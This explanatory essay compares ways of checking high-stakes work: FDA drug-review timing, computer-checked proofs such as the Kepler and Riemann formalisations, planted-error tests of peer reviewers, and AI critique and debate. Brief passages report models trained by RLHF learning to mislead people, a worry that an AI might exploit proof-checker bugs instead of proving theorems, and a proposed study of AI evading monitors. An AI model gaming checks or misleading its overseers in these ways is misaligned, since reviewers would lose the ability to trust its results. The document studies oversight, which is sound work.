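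The timing of approvals provides a better test, because there is no obvious reason why dangerous drugs should be ready in December. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) found that 18.64% of approvals in the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea came in December, more than twice the 8.3% that an even spread would give. Approvals also surged at the end of each month and before national holidays. Drugs approved in these surges were associated with more hospitalizations, life-threatening incidents and deaths, according to NBER's *Exploring the Timing of Reviews and Approvals of New Drugs* (2020). Cohen and colleagues think that regulators were rushing to finish pending work and reviewing less carefully. This is stronger evidence that haste does harm, though the December surge may partly reflect when companies choose to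 apply, since a burst of applications in February would reach a ten-month deadline in December.

Carpenter and colleagues suggest that the harm occurs in the last weeks of a review, when the FDA settles the warnings on the label. In a 2003 survey by government inspectors, FDA staff said they had too little time to discuss applications, and the inspectors worried that deadlines led the agency to rush its labels. Drugs reviewed under deadlines were also less likely to go before an advisory committee. The evidence that this happened most often just before the deadline is weaker, because the effect was statistically significant in only one of two models. If the explanation is right, the FDA could prevent some of the harm by starting work on the label earlier, without lengthening the review.

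### The cost of waiting

A slow or mistaken refusal also harms patients, but side-effect reports don't record that harm. One way to look for it is to follow the drugs the FDA turned down. *Scientific and Regulatory Reasons for Delay and Denial of FDA Approval* covers 302 applications for new drugs from 2000 to 2012. The FDA approved half of them at the first attempt. Another 71 were approved later, after a median delay of 435 days, and the other 80 had not been approved by the end of the study.

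For some of the 71 delayed drugs, the company had to find a better dose or provide stronger evidence, so the refusal may have made the drug safer or more useful. But for any drug that was ready the first time, patients waited more than a year without any benefit. The 80 drugs that never succeeded are even harder to judge, because a company that gives up seldom pays for the trial that would prove the FDA wrong. The FDA began publishing its refusal letters in 2025, which would have let outsiders examine its reasons, but it seems to have stopped (Liu 2026, *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*).

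In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008), the economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that faster reviews under the 1992 law had brought benefits equivalent to 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They estimated that drugs submitted under the law and later withdrawn for safety reasons had cost patients no more than about 56,000 years. On these figures, the deadlines did more good than harm, even if haste caused every withdrawal. But the comparison leaves out dangerous drugs that stayed on sale, and the estimated benefit depends on how much the new drugs were worth to patients.

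Carpenter and colleagues found that each safety withdrawal was associated with almost 30,000 additional reports of deaths among people taking the drug. They treat this figure as only suggestive of how much harm one bad drug might do, because a report does not establish that the drug caused the death, and many deaths go unreported.

The best length for a review depends on the drug. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new heart drug has a 95% chance of being sound, in which case it will save 5,000 lives a year. If it is unsound, it will kill 20,000 people before the FDA withdraws it. Six more months of review would catch one unsound drug in five. The extra review would be expected to save

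0.05 × 0.2 × 20,000 = 200 lives,

but the wait would be expected to cost

0.95 × 2,500 = 2,375.

For a hay fever drug with the same dangers, the extra review would still save 200 lives, and the delay would only mean that patients sneeze for longer. This is a good reason to give important drugs a shorter review, as the FDA does, even though some of them will turn out to be harmful.

### Reviews in one or two months

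In June 2025 the FDA announced vouchers for faster review of products that serve national priorities, such as meeting a large medical need, making drugs affordable or moving production to the United States. The agency usually aims to decide 6 to 12 months after submission (Tobolowsky, Butler and Livornese, 2025, *FDA’s New Priority Voucher Pilot Program Has Landed*). Companies with a voucher could expect a decision in one or two months.

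Starting earlier accounts for part of the time saved. According to the FDA's *FAQs* on the programme, companies must submit manufacturing data and a draft label at least 60 days before the full application, or 120 days if inspectors need to travel abroad. The agency also encourages them to send raw data early. The FDA's usual teams still review the evidence, but they discuss it with a council that includes senior officials, and the council then makes a non-binding recommendation.

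The reviewers also knew some of the products already. FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program* lists an approval meant to strengthen American antibiotic manufacturing and another for a higher dose of semaglutide, a weight-loss drug already on sale. Reviewers can work much faster when they only have to examine a change, as NuScale's reviewers did with its second reactor. Other approvals on the list were for new products, including the first gene therapy for inherited deafness.

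Peter Stein, who used to run the FDA's Office of New Drugs, called the one-to-two-month timeline almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers", according to RAPS's *DIA*. American Action Forum's *Assessing the FDA’s Commissioner’s National Priority Voucher Program* describes a different worry, that officials could use the vouchers to reward favoured companies. If they did, outsiders could no longer assume that an approval was based only on the evidence, even if every review were sound.

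*FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (McGovern, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the FDA had awarded 22 national priority vouchers and approved 12 of the drugs that received them, some at least eight months sooner than usual. But it had issued no new vouchers since its commissioner, Marty Makary, left in May. Reuters reported that the agency had shelved the programme and that career scientists were again setting the timetable for the nine drugs still in it, though the health department says it is continuing. *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that the agency has more than 1,000 unfilled jobs after a mass departure of staff in 2025.

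The FDA is also using AI. In June 2025 it gave its staff Elsa, a language model for reading, writing and summarising documents. The next month, CNN reported employees' complaints that Elsa had cited studies that did not exist. For the fast reviews, the agency is exploring AI agents for small parts of the work, such as checking that an application is complete, with a human reviewer overseeing them. A mistake in such a check would be fairly easy to spot, but if a summary left out a patient's liver failure, a reviewer would have to read the original records to notice.

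It is too early to tell whether the fast reviews missed more flaws. The first approval came in December 2025, and among cancer drugs with accelerated approval that needed a safety action, the first action came a median of 2.2 years after approval. Twelve drugs is also a very small sample. Even if about 7% of drugs approved through fast reviews later needed withdrawing, five times the rate in Downing's sample, there would be a 42% chance that all twelve stayed on the market.

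## Proofs that a computer can check

A drug trial includes only a small share of the people who will later take the drug, so even a perfect audit leaves some doubt about the rest. A correct mathematical proof covers every case. Until recently, the only way to look for mistakes in a long proof was to read it. Computers can now check every step, and in November 2026 they confirmed a famous result before any mathematician fully understood its proof.

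### The referees of the Kepler conjecture

In 1611 Johannes Kepler wrote that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the usual pyramid of cannonballs, which fills about 74% of it (exactly π/√18). Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof in August 1998, with about 250 pages of text and 3 gigabytes of computer code and data. The text reduced the infinitely many possible arrangements to a finite list of potential exceptions, and the programs eliminated them one by one.

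*Annals of Mathematics* gave the proof to a dozen referees, though most journals use one to three, according to the National Academies. The referees had to work out whether the programs did what the proof required, which they could not learn just by rerunning them. They did most of the work in a seminar that ran for three years. *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (Hales, Harrison and colleagues, 2009) quotes the editors' account of it. Every claim the referees tested in detail turned out to be essentially correct, but much of the proof was a mass of inequalities with little structure, and people could not reliably check them all.

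In 2003 the panel reported that it was 99% certain the proof was correct. Hales (2024) recalls in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* that the referees had by then become exhausted and quit. The *Annals* published a shortened version in 2005, and another journal published the full proof in 2006, nearly eight years after submission.

These referees were experts who could have redone any single part of the work, but not all of it. They missed a gap in the proof, which treated certain regions as simple polygons without fully justifying this. Hales found the gap while rewriting the proof and filled it in 2009, and the theorem held.

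### How a proof checker works

Hales was frustrated by the delay, and in January 2003 he announced Flyspeck, a project to rewrite the proof so that a computer could check it. This kind of proof, called a formal proof, starts with definitions and a precise statement of the theorem, followed by the proof itself, which can be extremely long. A small trusted program, the kernel, checks every step.

Suppose that a kernel accepts two things: 0 is even, and if any number n is even, so is n + 2. A proof that 4 is even then takes two lines:

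1. 2 is even, by the rule applied to 0.
2. 4 is even, by the rule applied to line 1.

The kernel tests the second line by confirming that line 1 is about the number 2 and that 2 + 2 is 4. This test doesn't depend on what the proof is meant to show. A proof that 34 million is even would have 17 million lines, and the kernel would make the same small comparison 17 million times. Someone who wants to rely on the result only has to read the two starting assumptions and the last line. As with the factors of 8,051, it doesn't matter who wrote the proof or whether they were honest.

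Real kernels have more rules, but not many. The kernel of HOL Light, the program that checked most of Flyspeck, is a few hundred lines long and has ten rules of inference and three axioms, the assumptions from which everything else must follow. People write proofs in larger steps, and other software fills in the small ones. That software can be complicated and have bugs without making the proofs less reliable, because the kernel checks whatever it produces.

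The kernel rejects even a sound proof if it skips a step, so it would have rejected the 1998 text. The team finished rewriting the proof in 2014, after an estimated 20 work-years, and produced about half a million lines. Hales, Adams and colleagues report in *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2015) that a computer can check the main argument in about five hours. Checking the inequalities took 5,000 processor-hours, or less than a week on 32 processors. Hales had replaced all the inequalities for the new proof, so these were not the ones the referees had struggled with. A Dutch university repeated the inequality check and got identical results.

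The team corrected hundreds of small errors along the way. In an early draft of the new proof, a bug had left two potential exceptions off a list of thousands. A human reader would have had little chance of noticing the omission.

The team had changed so much of the proof that it could not say whether the original was free of errors. But it had established that the theorem was true, which was enough for mathematicians. Similarly, if an official asks a company to rewrite its plan so that a computer can check it, any certificate will apply only to the rewritten plan.

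### The Riemann hypothesis

AI has made formal proofs far easier to write. Taylor (2026) writes in *Lean for the working mathematician* that any mathematician who subscribes to a leading AI model can now have their papers checked. Lean is the proof language that mathematicians use most.

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, with no paper to explain them. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions had run to more than 250,000 pages. The Flyspeck team produced about 25,000 lines per work-year, and at that rate 17 million lines would have taken 680 work-years.

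The people who maintain Lean and its shared library, Mathlib, certified the proof the next day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks:

- Experts had already examined the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and obtained the same file.
- Two separate programs confirmed that the theorem in the code was exactly the one in Mathlib.
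- Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

Loeffler and Stoll made the first check possible by publishing a formal statement, in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), more than a year before the proof existed. Like the plan for a drug trial, the statement was written in advance, so nobody could have shaped it to suit Alpöge's argument.

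Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, records that one checker took only 28 minutes to check the proof on a large computer and another took just over three. Older versions of two checkers rejected it because they could not handle one of its constructions, so those rejections were not evidence of an error in the proof.

On November 25, Luke Sernau and others at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. By the next day, the mathematician Michael Rubinstein had confirmed it with six different kernels.

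Understanding the proof will take longer. Rubinstein wrote a 265-page draft guide with three AI systems, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), but it still depends on thirteen claims that it does not fully prove.

On the day of Alpöge's announcement, another mathematician posted a 940-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis, written by a human in ordinary prose. Torres notes that readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours. AI can evidently speed up the search for flaws in a readable proof too, but if those readers had found nothing, the draft would still have needed years of refereeing.

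### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems. The next day it withdrew three of them because of a sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that the error broke the argument in one manuscript, and the other two depended on a construction from it. The three results therefore should not have been counted as independent.

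Three of the 722 manuscripts were withdrawn, or 0.4%, but that counts only errors found within a day. About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but none of those three did, as the mathematician Kevin Buzzard notes in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Nobody knows how many mistakes remain in the manuscripts without code.

The presence of Lean code doesn't mean that a computer has checked a paper's main result either. Of 290 results that came with Lean code, Buzzard found about 38, or roughly one in eight, where the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One manuscript announces a proof of a conjecture from 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed that the code always covered the main theorem.

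### Does the statement say what people meant?

A kernel can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but people have to judge whether it is the statement they wanted. Buzzard gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right at first glance:

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.

In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still accepts it as well-formed. This particular slip is harmless, because nobody could prove the statement.

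A slip that makes the statement easier to prove is more dangerous. If the author had typed "n ≥ 3 and n < 3", the statement would be true only because no number meets the condition, and a very short proof would pass. Similarly, if someone entered a dam's design limit as zero, the company could prove that the dam withstands every flood up to that limit.

The amount of reading varies enormously. Mathlib defines the Riemann hypothesis in a single line, using terms that experts have checked. The AI company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the theorem that classifies the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, and the statement of that theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest of these definitions carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system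 proved it. This is good evidence against random slips, since most of them would make the theorem false and so impossible to prove. It is weaker evidence against a slip that makes the theorem easier to prove, and it would be weaker still if whoever wrote the definitions wanted an easy theorem.

The Flyspeck team made its statement as easy to read as it could. For balls of radius 1, it says that every packing has some constant c such that, for every r ≥ 1,

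number of centres within distance r of the origin ≤ πr³/√18 + cr².

A ball of radius r has r³ times the volume of a ball of radius 1, so dividing by r³ gives the share of space filled. The right-hand side becomes π/√18 + c/r, and c/r approaches zero as r grows. The team also proved simple facts about its definitions, such as that squaring the square root of a positive number gives the original number. A reviewer who can't follow the main proof can still ask for tests like these.

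### Added assumptions and faulty checkers

Someone could "prove" the Riemann hypothesis in one line by adding it as an axiom. Lean can expose this by listing every axiom a theorem depends on. For Alpöge's proof, the list contained only Lean's three standard axioms.

Flyspeck was messier because its team used two proof programs and translated one key statement from the first to the second by hand. The team then used that statement as an assumption in the second program. Hales calls the translation the weakest link in the project. Hales and colleagues cite advice from Mark Adams, who audited the work, that an auditor "must assume malicious intent" and should not rely on honest mistakes being unlikely.

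The checker can be wrong too. In 2026 AI models became very good at finding software bugs and found several in Lean's kernel and in other checkers. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that people began to worry that an AI asked for a difficult proof might exploit such a bug instead of proving the theorem. He has not seen an AI do this unless someone had told it to try.

Breitner had Claude write a new checker, con-leche, along with a formal proof that it never accepts a false theorem. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) points out that this proof assumes ordinary set theory is free of contradictions and does not cover the software that turns con-leche into a running program. To guard against bugs in that software, Breitner made a second version in another programming language, whose software is very unlikely to have the same bug.

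Knight and Leveson's experiment is a reason for caution here, since programmers who worked separately still made the same mistakes. But a false proof would have to get past every checker, whereas in their experiment two wrong programs could outvote a correct one. A misunderstanding of Lean's logic shared by all the programmers could still let a false proof past all the checkers, though the proof about con-leche makes that less likely.

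Reviewers also need a powerful enough computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at 13 million lines of Lean that proved the real Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine ran out of memory. He declined to make any claim about the proof until he had seen it compile, so Anthropic gave him temporary access to a 96-core machine, which meant he was relying on the proposer's equipment. Such dependence was much less of a concern with the Riemann proof, because dozens of people compiled it.

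### Which parts of a plan can have a certificate

A proof shows that a conclusion follows from its assumptions. Mathematicians agree on their assumptions, but a proof that a dam is safe would need assumptions about how strong the rock is, how large a flood the river can produce and whether the builders used the right concrete. A kernel cannot test these assumptions or detect a danger that the proof leaves out. A formal version of NuScale's first risk assessment could have confirmed the total for every accident it listed, but the list omitted boron dilution.

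Writing such a proof would still help the official, because the kernel rejects any step that relies on an unstated assumption. She would get a complete list of the argument's assumptions, and could send someone to check some of them by drilling the rock or measuring a pipe. Some parts of her plan could also have their own certificates.

Software is the most obvious candidate for such proofs. Researchers have produced them for seL4, the core of an operating system, and for CompCert, a program that translates code into machine instructions. Most software has far less protection. Leangineering's *I built the RealWorld app in Lean 4* (2026) describes a complete web application written in Lean, but the developer proved only a few things about it and relied on ordinary engineering and tests for the rest.

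Claims about logistics can have certificates too. Suppose a relief agency must move 200 tonnes of food with 30 barrels of fuel. A truck carries 20 tonnes and burns 4 barrels, while a plane carries 10 tonnes and burns 3. If someone proposes a schedule, anyone can check it by adding up the loads and the fuel. The claim that no schedule will work also has a short certificate, the number 0.2. Trucks use 0.2 barrels per tonne and planes use 0.3, so 200 tonnes need at least 40 barrels, which is 10 more than the agency has.

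Real problems have thousands of constraints and need a multiplier like this for each. Ordinary software can find the multipliers, and nobody has to trust that software, because a checker only has to multiply and add to verify them. The Flyspeck team checked 43,078 problems this way in about 15 hours.

A control rule can also have a certificate. Suppose a program adjusts the dam's gates each day so as to halve the gap between the water level and its target, and the river can move the level by at most 1 metre in a day. If x is today's gap in metres and d is the river's effect, tomorrow's gap is

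x/2 + d, where d is between −1 and 1.

If today's gap is at most 2 metres, tomorrow's is at most 2/2 + 1 = 2 metres, and the same reasoning applies to each later day. The level therefore stays within 2 metres of its target for as long as the rule operates. A simulation could not prove this, however many days it covered.

For more complicated rules, software can search for an algebraic identity that proves the limit. Hales and colleagues describe this method for geometry, with a simple example. To show that b² ≥ 4ac whenever the equation ax² + bx + c = 0 has a real solution x, the software finds

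b² − 4ac = (2ax + b)² − 4a(ax² + bx + c).

The last bracket is zero because x is a solution, and a square is never negative. A reviewer can multiply out the brackets without knowing how the software found them.

In the dam example, the official can check the arithmetic herself, even if she does not trust whoever wrote the rule. But she would need a hydrologist to tell her whether the river could ever raise the water by more than a metre in a day, and an engineer to tell her whether the gates might jam.

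## How many flaws reviewers find in controlled tests

Unlike a proof checker, which examines every step, human reviewers skip things, and historical records rarely show how many. The NRC's advisory committee found the boron problem, for example, but nobody has a list of the problems it missed. Researchers can measure how much reviewers miss by planting known errors in a document, sending it to reviewers and counting the errors they find.

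### Errors planted in medical papers

For *Who Reviews the Reviewers?* (1998), William Baxt and colleagues wrote a paper about an imaginary trial in which the heart drug propranolol relieved migraine. They filled the paper with errors and sent it to everyone who reviewed for the journal *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. Of the reviewers who replied, 68% did not notice that the results failed to support the conclusions.

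The same year, Fiona Godlee, Catharine Gale and Christopher Martyn added eight weaknesses to a paper that the *BMJ*, a British medical journal, had already accepted. They tested whether reviewers found more weaknesses if they had to sign their reports or did not know who had written the paper. Neither made a difference. No reviewer spotted more than five of the eight, according to *The Peer Review Process*, and 16% spotted none.

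Sara Schroter and colleagues ran the largest test and published the results in 2008. They altered three reports of medical trials and sent them, one after another, to *BMJ* reviewers. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* reports that 607 reviewers were asked to take part. Between 418 and 522 of them reviewed each paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*.

| Test | Reviewers | Errors planted | Average share found |
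|---|---|---|---|
| Baxt and colleagues | 203 | 10 major, 13 minor | 34% of the major errors |
| Godlee and colleagues | 221 | 8 | 25% |
| Schroter and colleagues | 418 to 522 per paper | 9 major, 5 minor in each paper | 29% to 33% of the major errors |

A typical reviewer found between a quarter and a third of the serious errors, but the reviewers' verdicts were better than these figures suggest. In Baxt's test, 117 of the 199 reviewers who made a recommendation wanted to reject the paper and 15 wanted to accept it. Those 15 had found 17% of the major errors, while the reviewers who rejected the paper had found 39%.

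A paper with nine serious errors gives a reviewer nine chances to notice that something is wrong. If she has a one-in-three chance of finding each error, and the chances are independent, she will miss all nine only

(2/3)⁹ ≈ 2.6% of the time.

A reviewer will miss a paper's only serious error 67% of the time. A plan from a competent team is more likely to have one bad flaw than nine, so the share of errors found is probably a better guide to reviewing such a plan than the share of papers rejected.

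Planted errors might be easier or harder to find than natural ones, but the evidence on natural faults is no more encouraging. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study of published trials in which reviewers had identified only a fifth of the deficiencies in reporting. Many of these were omissions, such as failing to explain how patients were assigned to treatments, and reviewers may have noticed some of them but not thought them worth mentioning.

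These figures do not apply directly to reviews of a dam or a reactor. Journal reviewers are usually unpaid and spend a few hours on a paper, while the NRC's staff spent more than three years on NuScale's first design and could demand the company's calculations. The tests also counted only the planted errors that reviewers found, not their mistaken objections, so they cannot show how often the same reviewers would reject a sound paper.

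### Training the reviewers

Schroter's team also tested whether training helps by randomly assigning reviewers to a workshop, a self-teaching package, or no training. On the next paper, the two trained groups found about three of the nine major errors on average, compared with 2.1 for the untrained group. Six months later the advantage had disappeared. The trained reviewers had also become more likely to recommend rejection, which was right for these papers but might not be for a sound one.

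Other attempts did even less. *Effect of attendance at a training session on peer reviewer quality* (1998) compared reviewers who had chosen to attend a four-hour workshop with similar reviewers who had not. Editors rated the later reviews of the two groups about equally. In a more intensive four-year trial at the same journal, *Does mentoring new peer reviewers improve review quality?*, Houry, Green and Callaham (2012) randomly paired some new reviewers with experienced ones for their first three manuscripts. The mentoring did not improve their later reviews either. *Why training and specialization is needed for peer review* cites evidence that reviewers get worse with time, and suggests that it may be too late to teach researchers once they start reviewing.

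*Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* reports that early-career researchers with some training and an online checklist detected inadequate reporting in 120 published trials more accurately than the journals' usual process had. They looked for things that can be named in advance, such as a definition of the paper's main outcome. An official could use a similar checklist to find out whether an engineer has stated the length of every pipe, but it would not help with a danger that nobody had thought to list, such as pure water in NuScale's downcomer.

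### Two committees and the same papers

When nobody knows the right answer, organisers cannot run a planted-error test, but they can ask two groups to judge the same work and see how often they agree. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, has done this twice.

In 2014 two separate committees each decided on the same 166 papers, and they disagreed on 43, or 26%. The conference repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports that the committees disagreed on 23.0%. They were accepting about 22.7% of papers, so if both had chosen at random they would have disagreed on

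2 × 0.227 × 0.773 ≈ 35%.

The committees did better than chance, but not by much. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected 50.6%, compared with 77% if they had chosen at random. The overall agreement rate, also 77%, looks better mainly because both committees had to reject most papers, and many of their rejections coincided.

The rate at which the committees disagree sets a minimum on their average error rate. If every paper has one correct verdict, exactly one committee is wrong each time they disagree, so a disagreement rate of 23% means they are wrong at least 11.5% of the time on average. The disagreement rate does not set a maximum, because the committees may both be wrong when they agree, for example when they overlook the same flaw.

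The assumption that every paper has one correct verdict is doubtful here, because a conference has limited places and rejects many papers without serious errors. Its committees are partly choosing the most interesting of the sound papers. When the organisers asked why decisions had differed, the reasons included flaws that only one committee had found. If such a flaw was real, the other committee missed it, but a disagreement about whether a result is exciting does not show that either committee missed a flaw.

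The organisers of the 2014 experiment later traced the papers and measured their quality by their influence. They concluded that the process had been good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. A safety office could accept that pattern, since it only has to keep out dangerous plans. The finding does not show that reviewers would catch dangerous flaws, however, because a much-cited paper can still contain a serious error.

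### The risk that remains after a pass

A detection rate does not by itself tell the dam official how worried she should be about a plan that has passed. She also needs to know how common flawed plans are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of the plans submitted to her have a serious flaw. A reviewer finds the flaw one time in three and never objects to a sound plan. Out of 300 plans, 60 are flawed. The reviewer stops 20 of them and passes the other 40, along with all 240 sound plans. The chance that a plan is flawed after passing is

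40 ÷ (40 + 240) ≈ 14%.

The review has reduced the risk only from 20% to 14%. If three reviewers work independently and any of them can stop a plan, a flawed plan gets past all three with probability (2/3)³, or about 30%. The remaining risk is then

0.2 × 0.30 ÷ (0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8) ≈ 7%.

She would need eight such reviewers to get the risk below 1%. She would need more if the reviewers tend to miss the same flaws, as separate teams often do. If they all miss exactly the same flaws, the risk stays at 14% however many she hires.

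Extra reviewers, like a second team, also reject more sound plans. If each reviewer independently objects to 10% of sound plans and one objection is enough to stop a plan, three reviewers will stop 27% of sound plans and eight will stop 57%.

The result also depends heavily on how often proposers submit flawed plans. If 60% of the plans were flawed, half of those that passed a single reviewer would be flawed, so the same reviewer, working equally hard, would protect the official much less. A licensing office that has dealt with one competent company for years may therefore be relying more on the company's skill than on its own reviews, and might not notice until a worse company applies.

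### Proposals that nobody has carried out

The medical papers reported finished trials, but a reviewer of a plan has to judge work that has not happened yet. Researchers have recently tested how well people and AI models do this with research proposals.

In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton used Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 to write 135 proposals for AI safety experiments. One would test whether observing side effects such as delays helps an AI model evade the software that monitors it. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

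The researchers' first preferences agreed with those of other researchers only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Agreement rose to 68% when Baig and colleagues counted only preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence after discussion. For the final test, they also required the researcher's scores to differ by at least two points, which left 92 pairs. They estimate that another experienced researcher would agree with the preferred answer in these pairs 77% of the time.

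The best model tested, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the preferred answer on 60% of the pairs, and the worst matched it on about 41%. Someone tossing a coin for 92 pairs would usually score between 40% and 60%, so most of the models showed no clear ability to judge the proposals as the researchers did. Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% when it used more reasoning effort.

Baig and colleagues found two biases that hurt the models' performance. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. On 18 pairs of proposals written for the same question, hiding the question raised their accuracy by 17 points. An official can test for the first bias without any expertise by submitting the same two plans in both orders.

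TASTE measures agreement with researchers, and nobody has run all the experiments to find out which proposals were better. A model with excellent judgment would score badly if the researchers were wrong. The 77% figure also comes from pairs that Baig and colleagues selected because one researcher saw a clear difference, so it overstates how well people would do on ordinary pairs.

In the recorded discussions, 17% of the disagreements arose because one researcher had misread the proposal, and another 9% because one did not know about relevant earlier work. Talking can fix such mistakes quickly. But 23% came from different expectations about the facts, such as how widely a technique would work, and 21% came from weighing importance, novelty and feasibility differently. An experiment might settle a disagreement about the facts, but not one about how much novelty should count.

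On the forum LessWrong, a reader of *TASTE* objected that neither side had a fair chance. The researchers had only about ten minutes for each proposal, including discussion, while Fable 5 reasoned only briefly and could not search the web. The objection is reasonable because the test measured quick judgments, and an official with ninety days could demand much more careful ones.

### Better at experiments than at judging ideas

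Models do far better when they can try an idea and see the result. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended AI research problems. In each one, the model under test designed experiments, a separate AI agent coded and ran them, and the model used the results to decide what to try next. The coding agent was the same throughout, so a model could not score well just by being a better programmer. Twenty-four human experts also worked on the problems, at least two on each.

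The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, beat the best expert attempts. It reached the same score with less than half as much computing (a ratio of 2.3, with a 95% range from 1.15 to 4.37), and an average run cost about a thirtieth as much. By this measure, the leading models' advantage has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Measured by final scores, it has doubled only every 14.6 months.

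In TasteVal, the model can abandon a bad idea after seeing its bad result, whereas in TASTE it has to pick the better idea from its description alone. Someone deciding whether to fill a reservoir is in a position closer to TASTE, unless she can let the water rise in stages.

Two other tests, both from November 2026, seem to contradict each other. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), six models wrote more than 90,000 proposals using only the literature available in 2025. The proposals matched the broad directions researchers took the following year, but fell far behind on specific approaches.

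The disagreement probably comes from the scoring. *IdeaTaste* rewards a proposal for resembling what people later published, so an excellent approach that nobody else thought of would count against the model. Hall and Myers compared quality, so a model could beat the original. Neither test measures whether a model would notice a serious flaw in someone else's plan.

A model that does well on benchmarks can still fall short on ordinary work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. None met the standard the group expects of its employees, not even the two that ranked highest on the group's index of AI capabilities. An official choosing among AI reviewers might therefore learn more by planting errors in old plans and counting how many each one finds than by looking up their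 rankings.

### Judges who get help from AI

In Leike's method, an AI system points out possible flaws for a person to check. William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI tested an early version in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). People who read a model's criticisms of a summary found about 50% more flaws in it than people who worked alone.

In the official's case, an improvement of that size would raise the chance of finding a flaw from one in three to one in two. The risk that a plan is flawed despite passing review would fall from 14% to 11%. A critic that doubled her detection rate would cut that risk to about 8%, nearly as low as the 7% she would get from three independent reviewers. These figures assume that the critic causes no false alarms.

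In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI had language models review computer code containing planted bugs, much as Baxt had tested doctors. The models caught more bugs than paid human reviewers but also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with a model caught about as many real bugs as the model did alone and reported fewer false ones. But they had to know enough about code to dismiss a false report, and the dam official did not know enough about clay to do the same.

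Debate is a way to help a judge who knows less than the debaters. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues asked people questions about a story they were not allowed to read. Two AI models that had read it argued for different answers and could support them with quotations that software had checked. People chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without help. For weaker AI models acting as judges, the figure rose from 48% to 76%.

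These judges could have understood the text but were not shown it, so a quotation could settle many of the arguments. A lawyer cannot use a quotation to determine whether a model of fractured rock is reliable. Zachary Kenton and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). Debate clearly helped AI judges who could not see a text that the debaters had, but the results were mixed on tasks such as mathematics and logic, where the judges had the same information as the debaters but less skill.

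More recent experiments use questions on which people already have opinions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Salman Rahman and colleagues asked people to judge claims on subjects such as COVID-19. People were up to about ten percentage points more accurate after hearing two AI advisers argue opposite sides than after hearing a single adviser. The official in the dam case could easily do the same by asking one AI system to attack the plan and another to defend it.

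In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues studied a common way of training models, in which people reward the answers they approve of. Although nobody had told the model to deceive anyone, the training made it more convincing without making it more accurate. People working under time pressure became 24 percentage points more likely to accept a wrong answer to a reading question, and 18 points more likely to accept a faulty program.

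A persuasive proposer could undo most of the benefit of a review. If a well-argued plan reduced the official's chance of finding a flaw from one in three to one in ten, a plan that passed would still have an 18% chance of being flawed, compared with 20% without any review.

AI judges can also persuade each other of wrong answers. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025), Andrea Wynn and colleagues had several models discuss a question before answering it. Accuracy sometimes fell as the discussion went on, because models gave up correct answers after reading wrong arguments from the others. This happened even when the more capable models were in the majority. A reviewer who uses several models should therefore record each one's answer before they discuss the question.

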